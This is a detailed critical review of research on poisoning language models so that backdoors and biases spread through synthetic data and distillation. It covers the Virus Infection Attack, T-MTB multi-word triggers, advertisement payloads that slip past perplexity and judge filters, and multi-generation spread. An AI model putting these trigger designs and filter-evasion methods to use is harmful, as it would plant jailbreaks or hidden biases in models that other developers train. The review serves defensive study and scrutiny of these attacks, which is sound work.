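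The team makes a more serious error when it drops the infection term from the objective and calls what remains a lower bound. The term is the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so dropping it can never lower the total. If 20% of the answers to a query contain the payload, the term is log 0.2, or about −1.6, and dropping it overstates the objective by about 1.6. What remains is a valid lower bound only if the payload appears in every answer.

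The team assumes an ideal case in which the poisoned model has fully converged and reproduces the poisoned data exactly. The model would then be certain to write the payload only for queries whose training answers contain it, about 2% of the total in their experiments. For the other training queries, it would never write the payload, and the dropped term would be minus infinity. Convergence on A's data also does not determine what the model writes for B's different queries. Most versions of VIA produced infection rates many times the 2% poisoning rate, so the real models were not simply reproducing the payload's frequency in the training data.

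Full convergence would also make the anchor factor useless for choosing between anchors. If each question appears once in the data, a clean model that reproduced the data exactly would give the original continuation a probability of 1 after any anchor, so every anchor factor would equal 1.

The proof also replaces the poisoned model's probability of the original continuation, p̃(r | Q, l, c), with the clean model's, assuming that poisoning can only lower this probability from its clean value. This assumption is plausible after an anchor, where the payload takes up some of the probability, but it may not hold for every answer.

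Even if the product were a valid bound, a continuation's unpredictability would cancel out, because the probability of r appears in both the anchor factor's denominator and the continuation factor. Suppose r has a probability of 1% without the payload and 0.9% after it. The two factors together give 0.009 / 0.01, or 0.9. A predictable continuation with probabilities of 90% and 81% also gives 0.9. The payload factor then decides which anchor is better. An open-ended phrase may well leave more room for a payload, but that advantage should show up in the payload factor, which the score does not measure.

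In Equation 18 of the score's derivation, the team adds a numerator, the share of answers that contain the anchor, without giving a reason. Since a share is at most 1, this gives a valid lower bound, but the team presents the two quantities as equal in Equation 20. The team also replaces the probability of r given the question and the preceding text with the frequency of the anchor and r together in the dataset, which is a different quantity.

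The score is a lower bound on the logarithm of the anchor factor if the clean model predicts the continuation from the anchor alone and matches the frequencies in the data. In that case, no continuation has a probability above M(c) / N(c), so the anchor factor is at least N(c) / M(c) at every occurrence, and the score is the logarithm of that ratio. But a real model also uses the question to predict the continuation. A phrase that introduces the result of a calculation may have a high score because thousands of different numbers follow it in the data, even though a model that has just done the calculation can predict the number easily.

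The claim also covers one occurrence at a time, whereas the team's objective multiplies the factors over all occurrences. A phrase that appears 100,000 times, with its most common continuation following 5,000 times, has a score of 3.0, below the 4.6 of the first phrase in the table. Under the same assumption, the logarithm of its product is at least 300,000, while the first phrase's cannot exceed 10,000 × log 10,000, or about 92,000. The first phrase therefore has the higher score but the smaller product, even though the score is meant to approximate the product.

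The anchor score is thus a heuristic derived from the objective, and it needs experimental support. Experiments by Liang and colleagues give it mixed support. For all three payloads, four-token anchors infected more answers than either three-token anchors or insertion at a random point, but for two of the payloads, random insertion infected at least as many answers as three-token anchors. A defender who checked only the text after high-scoring phrases would miss a payload inserted at random.

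## Experiments over one hop with the Virus Infection Attack

Liang and colleagues tested VIA with the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same 2% poisoning rate as in their tests of ordinary poison. They trained the model with three passes through 4,000 or 5,000 examples, of which 80 or 100 were poisoned.

The six scenarios were also the same. Three spread a statement (the hostile opinion of Donald Trump, the false value of e, or the praise for OpenAI), each in three wordings. The other three used the jailbreak, negative-response and refusal backdoors.

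The team does not state how many answers it collected. Every infection rate for the three statements is a multiple of 0.02%, which is consistent with 5,000 answers, and the rates for the backdoors are consistent with 4,000. With that many answers, sampling error is at most about 1.5 percentage points either way, though a second training run might change a rate by more. The tables give one number per configuration, and the team explained in the conference's checklist that repeated runs were too expensive for some of its experiments.

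### Where the payload goes in the answer

The table shows the infection rates for the three statements. The first row repeats the rates for ordinary poison in question-and-answer form, and the other rows give the rates for variants of VIA.

| Position of the payload | Hostile opinion | False constant | Praise for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poison | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.06% |
| Start of the answer | 1.30% | 0.16% | 0.36% |
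| End of the answer | 77.96% | 0.22% | 73.38% |
| Random point | 65.14% | 40.38% | 66.74% |
| After a three-token anchor | 72.44% | 28.68% | 66.14% |
| After a four-token anchor | 85.64% | 62.38% | 87.82% |
| Three-token anchor, in answers similar to the payload | 57.92% | 57.48% | 58.00% |
| The same, with a model-written shell | 22.98% | 14.48% | 58.00% |

If B collected 5,000 answers from the model with the three-token anchor, about 3,620 would contain the hostile opinion, compared with ten for ordinary poison. A's training set had 100 poisoned examples, so A's poisoning rate does not limit B's.

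Four of the 21 VIA infection rates in the table are below 2%, although Liang and colleagues write that every configuration produced a rate far above that. The four are all three rates for a payload at the start of the answer and the rate for the false constant at the end.

Putting the payload at the end requires no search for anchors, yet it infected more answers than the three-token anchor for both the opinion and the praise. Only the four-token anchor did better. For the false constant, it infected 11 answers in 5,000, although the model had learned the payload and gave the false value in 89.47% of direct tests. That attack used OpenO1, whose answers contain long worked reasoning, so a limit on the length of generated answers may have cut many of them off before the last line.

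Choosing answers close in meaning to the payload doubled the infection rate of the false constant but lowered the rates of the other two payloads. The claim about e fits naturally in many places in a mathematics dataset, so tying it to mathematics reduces its spread only a little. The opinion and the praise went into Tulu-3, where few prompts touch their subjects, so tying them to those subjects reduces their spread more.

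The model-written shell reduced infection by more than half for the opinion and by three-quarters for the false constant. The infection rate for praise did not change, but this may be due to a copying error. The published table has another row, for payloads wrapped in plain quotation marks, that appears to describe the same experiment as the similarity row. The two rows match on five of six figures, but the infection rate for praise is 58.00% in one and 58.94% in the other. The row for the model-written shell also has 58.00%. One of these numbers may have been copied into the wrong row, so the shell's effect on the praise payload is uncertain.

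A shell can help hide a payload from the team's perplexity detector, which flags abrupt changes in how predictable a text is, but a high infection rate gives B other chances to notice it. Even at 14.48%, the lowest rate among the variants that spread well, a person who read 30 randomly chosen answers would have a 99% chance of seeing the payload at least once. A false value for e would stand out to that person in a recipe, but they might not notice praise for a company.

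### How well the upstream models learned the payload

The success rates for the three statements come from very small tests. Every published percentage for the hostile opinion matches a whole number of successes out of 41, and every percentage for the other two statements matches a whole number out of 19 (94.74%, for example, is 18 out of 19). Larger test sets could give the same percentages only if every count were a multiple of the same number, which is unlikely.

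The table converts the percentages back to counts and adds a 95% interval for each, calculated with Wilson's method, which works well for small samples. The intervals account for the small number of prompts but not for differences between training runs.

| Position of the payload | Hostile opinion, of 41 | False constant, of 19 | Praise, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poison | 41 (91–100%) | 19 (83–100%) | 1 (1–25%) |
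| End of the answer | 29 (56–82%) | 17 (69–97%) | 18 (75–99%) |
| Three-token anchor | 11 (16–42%) | 17 (69–97%) | 14 (51–88%) |
| Four-token anchor | 22 (39–68%) | 18 (75–99%) | 13 (46–85%) |
| Three-token anchor, similar answers | 19 (32–61%) | 19 (83–100%) | 12 (41–81%) |
| The same, model-written shell | 32 (63–88%) | 19 (83–100%) | 16 (62–94%) |

Liang and colleagues report that VIA lowers the success rate on the upstream model, to roughly 60% to 70% for the opinion and the praise. The results for the opinion confirm a drop, and for some variants it is much larger than reported. With the three-token anchor, the model expressed the opinion in about a quarter of the tests, compared with all of them under ordinary poison. The tests of the false constant are too small to show any loss.

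In the praise experiment, by contrast, ordinary poison barely taught the model to recommend the company. VIA raised the success rate to at least 63% in every variant except the one that put the payload first, which scored zero. The team does not explain why ordinary poison failed here. One guess is that, because one wording of the payload is a complete remark about technology companies in general, a model may learn it more easily as an aside than as the answer to a particular question.

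The trade-off between infection and upstream success therefore depends on the payload and does not appear among the VIA variants. Across the seven variants for the hostile opinion, the correlation between the two rates is about −0.1. Placing the payload at the end gave higher rates than the three-token anchor on both measures, and the difference in success, 29 out of 41 against 11 out of 41, is too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. The model-written shell had the highest success rate on the opinion and the second-lowest infection rate. Its success rate was 32 points higher than that of the same payload in quotation marks, with an interval of roughly 12 to 52 points.

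An attacker who cares about A's users might accept the shell's lower infection rate, but an attacker who wants to reach B has little reason to use a shell unless A's or B's data is filtered.

### Backdoors written out as sentences

In the backdoor scenarios, the VIA payload is a sentence that describes the backdoor. The team also tried a poison set made up of half ordinary backdoor examples and half VIA examples. The table shows two of the five designs, BadNet (one rare trigger word) and CTBA (several trigger words together).

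| Design and poison | Jailbreak ASR | Jailbreak IR | Negative response ASR | Negative response IR | Refusal ASR | Refusal IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet, ordinary | 85.86% | 0.05% | 99.50% | 0.15% | 100.00% | 0.02% |
| BadNet, VIA | 89.90% | 64.53% | 56.57% | 52.97% | 58.29% | 56.92% |
| BadNet, mixture | 77.40% | 46.37% | 100.00% | 70.82% | 100.00% | 78.72% |
| CTBA, ordinary | 89.90% | 0.12% | 100.00% | 0.45% | 99.50% | 0.40% |
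| CTBA, VIA | 87.88% | 53.65% | 18.50% | 61.42% | 27.50% | 64.15% |
| CTBA, mixture | 83.16% | 54.10% | 100.00% | 67.25% | 99.00% | 64.55% |

VIA raised infection rates from below 0.5% to between 22% and 67% across all five designs. Used alone, it weakened the negative-response and refusal backdoors in four of the five. In Sleeper, whose ordinary version was already weak, the negative-response rate doubled and the refusal rate fell slightly. The mixture restored success rates to at least 98% in every design except Sleeper.

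The mixture did so with half as many infectious examples, and the infection rate hardly fell. In 10 of the 15 combinations of design and behaviour, the mixture had a higher infection rate than VIA alone. If the infection rate were proportional to the number of VIA examples, it would have fallen by about half in every combination.

The jailbreak results are hard to interpret because Liang and colleagues did not publish scores for a clean model, as they did in their table for the three statements, where the clean model scored zero throughout. All 15 jailbreak success rates lie between 77% and 93%, across designs and kinds of poison. Llama 3 comes in a version without safety training, and the team describes its model only as pretrained. If they used that version, it may have complied with most harmful requests before it was poisoned. Without scores for a clean model, or for the same requests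 without the trigger, readers can't tell how much of the success rate is due to the backdoor.

The negative-response and refusal tests are more informative. Each used about 200 prompts, which gives a margin of error of about seven percentage points for rates near 50%, and ordinary poison produced rates close to 100%. But these tests also lack a clean baseline and a false trigger rate. A model trained on many sentences about refusing might refuse more often in general, and the published results cannot distinguish this from a backdoor that responds to the trigger.

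It is also unclear what the infection rate counts for backdoors. The three statements are simple to count because each is a fixed sentence. A backdoor written out as a sentence contains a prompt and a response that vary from example to example. Liang and colleagues define an infected answer as one that contains "the targeted poisoning content" without saying how much of the sentence must appear. An answer that reproduced the framing but garbled the trigger might count as infected even if the next model could learn nothing about the trigger from it.

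Even a perfect copy only describes the backdoor, and B's model may not learn to act on the description. The upstream models trained with VIA alone are partial evidence that it could, because they also saw only descriptions and showed the negative-response and refusal behaviours in 18.5% to 64% of tests with the trigger. The effect might be stronger in B, which would train on descriptions in more than half of its answers, compared with 2% for the upstream models. But an infection rate of 60% does not by itself mean that B has a working backdoor.

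### What happened to the downstream model

Liang and colleagues write in their abstract that VIA raises the attack success rate of downstream models to levels comparable to those of the poisoned upstream models, but neither of the main tables contains a downstream success rate. Both tables report how the upstream model behaves and how often its answers contain the payload, so they cover the step from A's model to B's data but not the step from B's data to B's model. The body of the paper blurs this difference by describing the mixture as having "a strong IR on downstream models", although the team counted infections in text that the upstream model wrote.

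The paper's evidence on downstream models is a plot of success rates over five generations of training. The plot is relevant to the claim in the abstract, but it does not replace a table comparing each scenario's downstream success rate with that of a clean model trained the same way.

Liang and colleagues note in a footnote that the mixture does not guarantee a high success rate downstream, because the downstream models still learn only from VIA examples. This makes the gap more important. The 100% success rates in the mixture rows are for A's model only.

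The missing step is more plausible for the three statements. If 72% of B's training answers contain the same hostile sentence, B's model will very likely write it too. It is less certain that the model will also express the opinion when a user asks about the politician, because A's model did so in only 11 of 41 tests after training on such asides.

*Unleashing Stealthy Backdoor Pandemic by Infecting a Single Diffusion Model* presents Eidolon, an attack on image generators with the same aim as VIA. Eidolon plants a backdoor in one text-to-image model so that it passes to the many models that other people train on the generated images, without the attacker taking part in that training. Because Eidolon targets a different kind of model, it supports the general idea that attacks can spread through synthetic data but does not confirm any of VIA's figures.

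### How 2% became 70%

The most surprising result is the size of the increase. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training data would write the payload in about 2% of its answers to similar prompts. Training pushes towards that figure. Let x be the probability that the model includes the payload in an answer. If 2% of the training answers contain it, the average loss from that one decision is

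−0.02 log x − 0.98 log(1 − x),

which is lowest at x = 0.02, where it equals about 0.10. At x = 0.78, the rate for an opinion placed at the end of the answer, it is about 1.49. Liang and colleagues do not explain why their models moved so far from the minimum.

An answer might offer many places to insert the payload. If the model writes it at each of n places with a probability of 2%, the share of infected answers is

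IR = 1 − 0.98^n.

| Insertion chances per answer (n) | Share of answers infected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 64 | 73% |
| 96 | 86% |

The three-token anchor would need about 64 chances per answer to reach 72.44%, and the four-token anchor would need about 96 to reach 85.64%. No ordinary answer repeats a single phrase that often, but an attacker who uses several anchors would have more chances, and random insertion allows a chance between any two tokens.

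The formula also overstates the chance of a payload at each point in an answer, because the attacker poisoned 2% of the answers, not 2% of the points in them. Suppose answers are 500 tokens long and each poisoned answer contains one payload at a random point. The payload would then follow only 0.004% of the tokens in the training data, and a model that copied this frequency would put a payload in 2% of its answers, however many points in each one could hold it.

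A small error at each token could still add up over a long answer. To infect 65% of 500-token answers, as random insertion did, the model must start the payload after about 0.21% of tokens. That is about 50 times too often, but it adds only about 0.002 to the loss at each token, and a short training run might not correct an error that small. The anchored payloads could have spread for the same reason, with the error concentrated after certain phrases.

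This explanation fails for payloads at the end of the answer. An answer ends once, so n is 1 and the formula gives 2%, but the measured rates are 77.96% and 73.38%. The error is also concentrated at that one point instead of being spread in small pieces over hundreds. A model with a 78% chance of writing the payload there incurs a loss of about 1.5 on each of the 4,900 clean training answers, and three passes through the data should have corrected it.

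Sampling that favours the most likely tokens can help a payload appear after an anchor, but it does not explain these rates. At the end of an answer, the model is most likely to stop, so such sampling would make the payload rarer.

A missing end marker in the training examples could explain the result. Training text normally ends with a marker that teaches the model to stop. Without it, the model would see what follows a finished answer only in the 100 poisoned examples, and would learn to write the payload after almost every answer it finished. This would also fit the low rate for the false constant, if many of the long mathematical answers reached a length limit before they finished. It would not explain the results for random insertion or anchors, and the team does not say in its description of the set-up how the training examples ended.

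Another possibility is that more than 2% of the training answers contained the payload. The results for payloads at the start are evidence against a general mistake of this kind. A model trained mostly on answers that open with the payload would open most of its own answers that way, but these models did so at most 1.3% of the time.

Liang and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can look for the cause. They could count the payloads in the training file, check for the stop marker, and train on the end-of-answer version again with the marker in place. If the infection rate then fell to about 2%, the training format would have caused the high rates for that placement, and payloads placed there would pose little risk to a developer who marks the ends of its training answers. If the rate stayed near 78%, the models would be amplifying a rare pattern for some other reason,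 and B could infer even less about the share of poison in its own data from the small share in A's.

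## Experiments with backdoors built to survive distillation

The Virus Infection Attack works only if the teacher model writes the payload into its answers, because the student learns it from that text. T-MTB, a backdoor that De Muri and colleagues designed in 2025, keeps the payload out of nearly all the text and relies on the student copying the teacher's probabilities. Earlier work also built backdoors to survive distillation. Ge and others did so for image classifiers in 2021, and *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did so for text classifiers. Both attacks simulate distillation with a stand-in student and assume that the attacker knows the real student's training data.

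### Common words in a rare combination

Ordinary backdoors mostly fail to pass to B because their triggers hardly ever appear in B's prompts. A T-MTB trigger consists of several words (three in the main experiments) that are each common in the dataset the attacker expects B to use but seldom occur in the same prompt. In the version designed for Alpaca, each word appears in 3,800 to 5,400 of the roughly 52,000 instructions, and all three appear together in 128. The triggers designed for ShareGPT, a collection of real user conversations, and CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks, never appear in full in those datasets.

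Suppose the payload is a switch to French. On a prompt with none of the words, the teacher's odds of answering in French are 1 to 100,000, and each word multiplies those odds by 100. The odds are 1 to 1,000 with one word, 1 to 10 with two, and 10 to 1, or about 91%, with all three. If B sends 10,000 prompts that contain exactly one of the words, it gets about ten French answers, few enough to overlook among 52,000. With logit distillation, however, the training targets for all 10,000 answers include the hundredfold rise. A student that learns the effect of each word separately will answer in French when all three appear, even if it has never seen them together.

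The way the attacker trains the teacher probably explains why a single trigger word makes it more likely to produce the payload. The attacker scatters the three trigger words through the poisoned prompts and deletes every clean example that contains any of them. De Muri and colleagues delete these examples to sharpen the contrast between clean and poisoned data, but this also leaves no examples in which one of the words is followed by a normal answer. Training therefore does little to teach the model that one word is not enough.

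One experiment tested whether individual trigger words carry the backdoor by removing from Alpaca every instruction that contains a trigger word, then restoring these instructions in stages. The backdoor transferred to the student more strongly as more instructions were restored. Most of the effect came from instructions with exactly one trigger word, probably because these are by far the most numerous.

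### What the attacker must know and control

T-MTB requires a stronger attacker than VIA, one who trains and publishes the whole teacher and can therefore use any amount of poison. For the French payload, De Muri and colleagues combined 10,000 poisoned examples with about 40,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of around 20%, compared with 2% in the VIA experiments. T-MTB also requires B to use logit distillation, and the student must share the teacher's token vocabulary so that their probabilities can be compared token by token.

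The attacker must also guess which dataset B will use, though guessing a similar one can be enough. With a trigger designed for Alpaca and a Llama 3 teacher, students answered triggered prompts in French 62.8% of the time when B distilled on Alpaca, 50.2% on CodeAlpaca, 13.4% on ShareGPT and 10.6% on mathematics problems. Drawing trigger words from Alpaca, CodeAlpaca and ShareGPT raised the rate to 67.9% on ShareGPT and 64.0% on CodeAlpaca, but lowered it to 31.1% on Alpaca and to zero on mathematics problems.

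### Success rates beside false trigger rates

The table shows the results when the attacker guessed correctly that B would use Alpaca. De Muri and colleagues tested the jailbreak on 300 harmful requests and the French payload on 500 prompts from real users, and averaged three runs. The last column is the student's success rate minus its false trigger rate, which is how much the trigger increases the behaviour.

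| Payload | Teacher and student | Teacher FTR | Teacher ASR | Student FTR | Student ASR | Added by trigger (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Qwen2.5 to smaller Qwen2.5 | 4.3% | 98.4% | 45.3% | 63.3% | 18.0 |
| Jailbreak | Llama 2 to Llama 2 | 3.1% | 96.3% | 5.1% | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| Jailbreak | Llama 2 to Mistral | 4.0% | 98.1% | 21.1% | 20.7% | −0.4 |
| Jailbreak | Llama 3 to smaller Llama 3 | 3.1% | 99.0% | 1.9% | 23.9% | 22.0 |
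| French | Qwen2.5 to smaller Qwen2.5 | 2.8% | 82.9% | 1.7% | 49.7% | 48.0 |
| French | Llama 2 to Llama 2 | 4.1% | 89.8% | 1.9% | 62.8% | 60.9 |
| French | Llama 2 to Mistral | 4.1% | 89.8% | 3.3% | 68.6% | 65.3 |
| French | Llama 3 to smaller Llama 3 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 1.9% | 62.8% | 60.9 |

The Qwen student has the highest jailbreak success rate, but most of its compliance does not depend on the trigger. Out of 300 harmful requests, it complied with about 190 with the trigger and about 136 without it. The Llama 2 student complied with only 76 with the trigger and 15 without it, so the trigger added about as much in both students. The main difference is that the Qwen student lost most of its training to refuse, although its teacher still refused nearly everything without the trigger.

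It is unclear whether the poison caused that loss, because the team published no results for a Qwen student distilled from a clean teacher. Distillation on harmless data can weaken refusals without any backdoor. Students of a clean Llama 3 teacher complied with 9% to 10% of the harmful requests after distillation on Alpaca, ShareGPT or CodeAlpaca, and with 20% after distillation on mathematics. The Mistral student complied with about a fifth of the requests with or without the trigger, so it did not inherit the backdoor.

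The French payload gives a clearer test because a clean model almost never answers an English prompt in French. All four students responded strongly to the trigger and kept false trigger rates below 4%. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 students have the same two figures, 62.8% and 1.9%, in separate tables of the paper, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

The French results also cast doubt on whether the teacher's text would look clean. The teachers answered between 2.8% and 4.4% of ordinary prompts in French, compared with 0.2% for the clean Llama 3 model. At 4%, B's 52,000 answers would include about 2,000 in French, which B would very likely notice. The rate may be lower on Alpaca, because its instructions are shorter than real users' messages and have less room for the trigger words. De Muri and colleagues don't report how many French answers were in the students' training data, so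 readers can't tell how much of the backdoor passed through the text.

The jailbreak is harder to notice, because few of B's prompts are harmful requests. The attacker can also make the teacher look safer than a clean model by training it on extra refusals. Without the trigger, the backdoored Llama 3 teacher complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the clean one. Its scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, but its score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 55% to 46%.

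The jailbreak rate of the Llama 3 students varied from 11.0% to 78.9% depending on B's training settings, although De Muri and colleagues describe the attack as robust to them. The highest rate came from a learning rate five times the default, which also raised the false trigger rate to 18.0% and cut the student's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 60% to 38%. Few developers would keep a student with those results. With LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, the French payload reached 80.5% with a false trigger rate of 2.7% and almost no loss on MMLU.

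For each dataset, the team also picked the trigger that passed most strongly to the student, so the figures are upper estimates for the method. A real attacker could make the same choice by first distilling a few students.

### The same prompts, with and without the teacher's probabilities

De Muri and colleagues did not test T-MTB on a student trained only on the teacher's text. Mansurov and colleagues ran such a test a year later, with a refusal as the payload. They built a T-MTB-style trigger from three words that are frequent in Dolly, a public set of human-written instructions, and trained the teachers on about 950 examples, half of them poisoned. Each student then trained on the same 3,000 Dolly prompts, using either the teacher's written answers or its probabilities. The table shows how often each student refused.

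| Student | Text: with trigger | Text: without trigger | Probabilities: with trigger | Probabilities: without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 3.0% | 1.0% | 69.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 2B | 0.0% | 1.0% | 56.5% | 6.0% |
| Average | 1.1% | 0.9% | 57.5% | 4.9% |

The text-trained students did not learn the backdoor, but all the others learned some of it. The two smaller students learned less of it than the larger students in the same family, which had started from the same base model as their teacher. Most of these figures again come from single training runs.

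When students learned from the same teachers' probabilities over number sequences, whose prompts contain none of the trigger words, they refused an average of only 5.0% of triggered prompts. This supports the account of how T-MTB works, because the backdoor did transfer when B's prompts contained the individual words.

Three triggers that were not common words (a rare word and two arbitrary numbers) also transferred to the students to some extent. Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities on Dolly refused about 22% of prompts containing one of them. The rare triggers that De Muri and colleagues tested hardly transferred, perhaps because their payload was a jailbreak, which harmless prompts do not bring out.

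Another explanation is that the students learned to refuse prompts that look wrong. Mansurov and colleagues read the refusals and found that in many of them the student objected to the trigger. When a request for a database query contained the rare word, one student replied that the word was not valid in the query language. With the common-word trigger, students often claimed not to understand the question, and the inserted words had made many prompts ungrammatical. The base models answered the same prompts, so the students picked up the habit from the teacher. But if a student refuses garbled prompts in general, it has not inherited a particular trigger.

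To separate the two, a tester would insert three other common words at random and check whether the student still refused. Sumit and colleagues ran this control with wrong strings. They also point out that Yang and others, who introduced the false trigger rate in 2021, used it to measure how often fragments of a trigger set off a backdoor. De Muri and colleagues and Mansurov and colleagues instead measured it on prompts with no trigger inserted. The rate on fragments would be more informative for a backdoor that relies on a single word making the teacher more likely to produce the payload.

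The students learned to refuse, but not in the teachers' words. The teachers always refused with one fixed sentence of about 20 tokens. On triggered prompts, the Gemma 4B student that learned from probabilities gave that sentence an average log-probability of −0.58 per token, so its chance of writing the whole sentence was roughly e^(−0.58 × 20), or 1 in 100,000. A defender who searched the student's answers for the teacher's sentence would be very unlikely to find it.

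Knowledge of test questions, by contrast, passed about equally well through text and probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues trained separate teachers on benchmark questions and distilled them into students using the Dolly dataset. On GPQA, students gained an average of 4.8 percentage points over their base models, whether they learned from text or probabilities. On ARC-Challenge, they gained 3.2 points from text and 2.5 from probabilities.

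The GPQA test has only 198 questions, so the gain there is nine or ten questions per student. The ARC result is more reliable. The smallest Qwen student scored 57.3% after learning from text written by a benchmark-trained teacher and 49.2% after learning from a clean teacher's text. When it learned from the teachers' probabilities instead, the scores were 56.7% and 49.0%.

### Biases that pass through the text

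The advertising attack of Chaudhari and colleagues also spreads through ordinary answers, and it needs neither a trigger nor the teacher's probabilities. The attacker adds examples to A's training data in which a normal answer ends with an advertisement for a fictitious company. In the targeted version, all the examples come from one task, summarising product reviews. In the untargeted version, they come from all the tasks in B's collection. A's training data had 10,000 examples from 20 tasks, and B collected 5,000 answers on ten different tasks. The table shows how often the models added the advertisement, averaged over three runs, and clean models never added it.

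| Attack | Poisoned examples | Tested on | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 25 (0.25%) | The chosen task | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| Targeted | 25 (0.25%) | Other tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Untargeted | 50 (0.5%) | B's tasks | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Untargeted | 50 (0.5%) | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

If the teacher behaved on B's prompts as it did in the tests, the untargeted attack put advertisements into about 3,460 of B's 5,000 answers, an infection rate of 69%. VIA reached infection rates in that range with four times the poisoning rate. The targeted attack affected about 347 answers, or 6.9% of B's data, which is still 28 times A's poisoning rate.

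The design of the experiment helps to explain these rates. A's and B's tasks did not overlap, so A's clean data had no examples of the tasks that the attacker poisoned. In A's training data, every summary of a product review came with an advertisement. If A had also trained on 500 clean summaries, the 25 poisoned ones would have made up about 5% of that task, and the teacher might have learned the behaviour less well. Unlike a VIA attacker, this attacker also needs a sample of B's prompts.

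The overlap also matters for the last row of the table. A's teacher learned from thousands of clean examples that most tasks come without advertisements. B's student was trained on answers that contained advertisements about two-thirds of the time, on every task, which would make it more likely to add them to new tasks.

The increase from teacher to student is small on the tasks in B's data, and for the targeted attack it is within the variation between runs. But the student's rate was higher than the teacher's in every comparison that Chaudhari and colleagues made with other payloads. Those payloads included a phishing link in product summaries (82.8% for the teacher and 92.2% for the student), children's poems always set in the United States (76.0% and 89.0%), and a weak way of generating passwords in code (75.8% and 88.5%).

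Several of these tests used a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student. The advertisement also passed from a Qwen teacher to a Gemma student, which added it to 46.8% of its answers on new tasks, compared with 1.6% for the teacher. This can work across model families because the student needs only the teacher's text, which it can split into its own tokens.

Access to the teacher's probabilities made little difference. On B's tasks, students of the untargeted teacher added the advertisement to 70.4% of answers after learning from text and 72.2% after learning from probabilities. On new tasks, the text-trained students added it slightly more often, at 36.6% against 32.8%. For the targeted attack, learning from probabilities raised the rate by about four percentage points.

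Chaudhari and colleagues also tried three kinds of filter on the poisoned examples before A trained on them. None picked out the poison.

- A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model considers improbable. The poisoned answers had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for clean ones, so the filter would have discarded clean answers first. But the attacker had written the poison with Gemma2-27B, and the filter used the same model, which naturally gives high probability to its own writing.
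- Three automatic detectors of toxic, hurtful or prejudiced language gave the poisoned answers scores similar to or better than those of the clean ones. This is no surprise, since an advertisement is none of these things.
- Another language model, asked to rate bias from 1 to 10, gave the poisoned answers the same low scores as clean ones. The attacker had rewritten them repeatedly against a similar judge, which reduced their average score from 2.8 to 1.6.

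These tests cover A's data, in which one example in 200 to 400 was poisoned. With the untargeted attack, however, more than two-thirds of B's answers mention the same company, so a simple count of names would expose the attack. The narrative biases, such as the poems set in the United States, contain no fixed name to count. For those, Chaudhari and colleagues recommend writing down what an acceptable answer to each task may contain and checking answers against that. For example, a review summary should not suggest other products.

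### What each design needs at the next hop

Suppose a developer C distils B's model in turn. If B's model writes advertisements or VIA statements, C's model can pick them up from B's text alone. C can buy that text through an ordinary paid service, and C's model can belong to any model family.

T-MTB also needs the teacher's probabilities at every hop, so B must have those of A's model, and C must have those of B's model. B can get them if A publishes its weights, as the attacker would. But if B sells only answers, C has no probabilities to learn from, and the backdoor will probably stop there. C would also need prompts that contain the trigger words and a model with the same vocabulary as B's.

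T-MTB might pass through text because Alpaca contains 128 instructions with all three of its trigger words. A teacher that answered nine out of ten of these in French would give B about 115 examples of the complete backdoor. That is close to the 150 triggered prompts from which some of Sumit and colleagues' students learned a backdoor, although those prompts were 5% of a much smaller training set. Mansurov and colleagues' result does not rule this out, because their text-trained students had only 3,000 prompts and a different trigger. The French answers would be easy to spot, however.

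On-policy distillation also requires the teacher's probabilities. In *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, the triggers are uncommon but natural words that appear in both the teacher's and the student's training prompts. The harmful answers appear only in the teacher's own training, so B can inspect every prompt without finding one. To repeat the attack on C, someone would have to get the trigger into C's prompts too.

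Both teams tested the T-MTB design over only one hop. The success rate of the Llama 2 jailbreak fell from 96.3% in the teacher to 25.3% in the student, and that of the French payload fell from 89.8% to 62.8%. If a second hop kept the same fraction of each, C's model would answer about 44% of triggered prompts in French and comply with about 7% of triggered harmful requests. That is barely more than the 5.1% of harmful requests that B's model complied with without the trigger. The actual rates could be lower still, because the attacker chose the trigger words to suit B's dataset and C may use a different one.

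## Infection across several generations of models

Most experiments on infectious poison stop after a second model has trained on the first one's output. In a short appendix, Liang and colleagues tested VIA across five generations of models. They fine-tuned the first on poisoned data and each later one on the previous model's answers. They repeated the experiment with ordinary poison and measured the attack success rate of every model.

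### Five generations of VIA

Only the first generation trained on the attacker's own examples, so the test apparently covers four steps from one model to the next. The success rate of ordinary poison fell sharply after the first generation, while VIA's held steady and sometimes rose.

A rise is plausible because later models are trained on far more of the payload. With the three-token anchor, the hostile opinion appeared in 2% of the first model's training answers but would appear in about 72% of the next model's.

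Liang and colleagues published the results only as a graph, without the underlying numbers, and gave no infection rate for any generation. The success rate is not a substitute for the infection rate. The model trained on ordinary poison expressed the opinion in every test but almost never in answers to ordinary prompts, and what the next model learns depends on those answers.

If each model started from a clean copy of the base model, a high success rate in the fifth generation would still show that the payload had kept appearing in the data. Liang and colleagues do not state whether the models started this way. If they continued training the previous generation's weights, some of the later success could be left over from the original poisoning. The fall in success rate under ordinary poison is some evidence for clean starts, since a model that keeps its weights and trains on its own answers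 is unlikely to lose what it has learned.

The team also does not mention filtering the generated data or mixing it with other data. If each model trained only on its predecessor's answers, the conditions strongly favored the attacker. A real developer would usually add text from other sources, and each clean example lowers the share of poisoned examples in the next model's training data.

### How much synthetic data the payload needs

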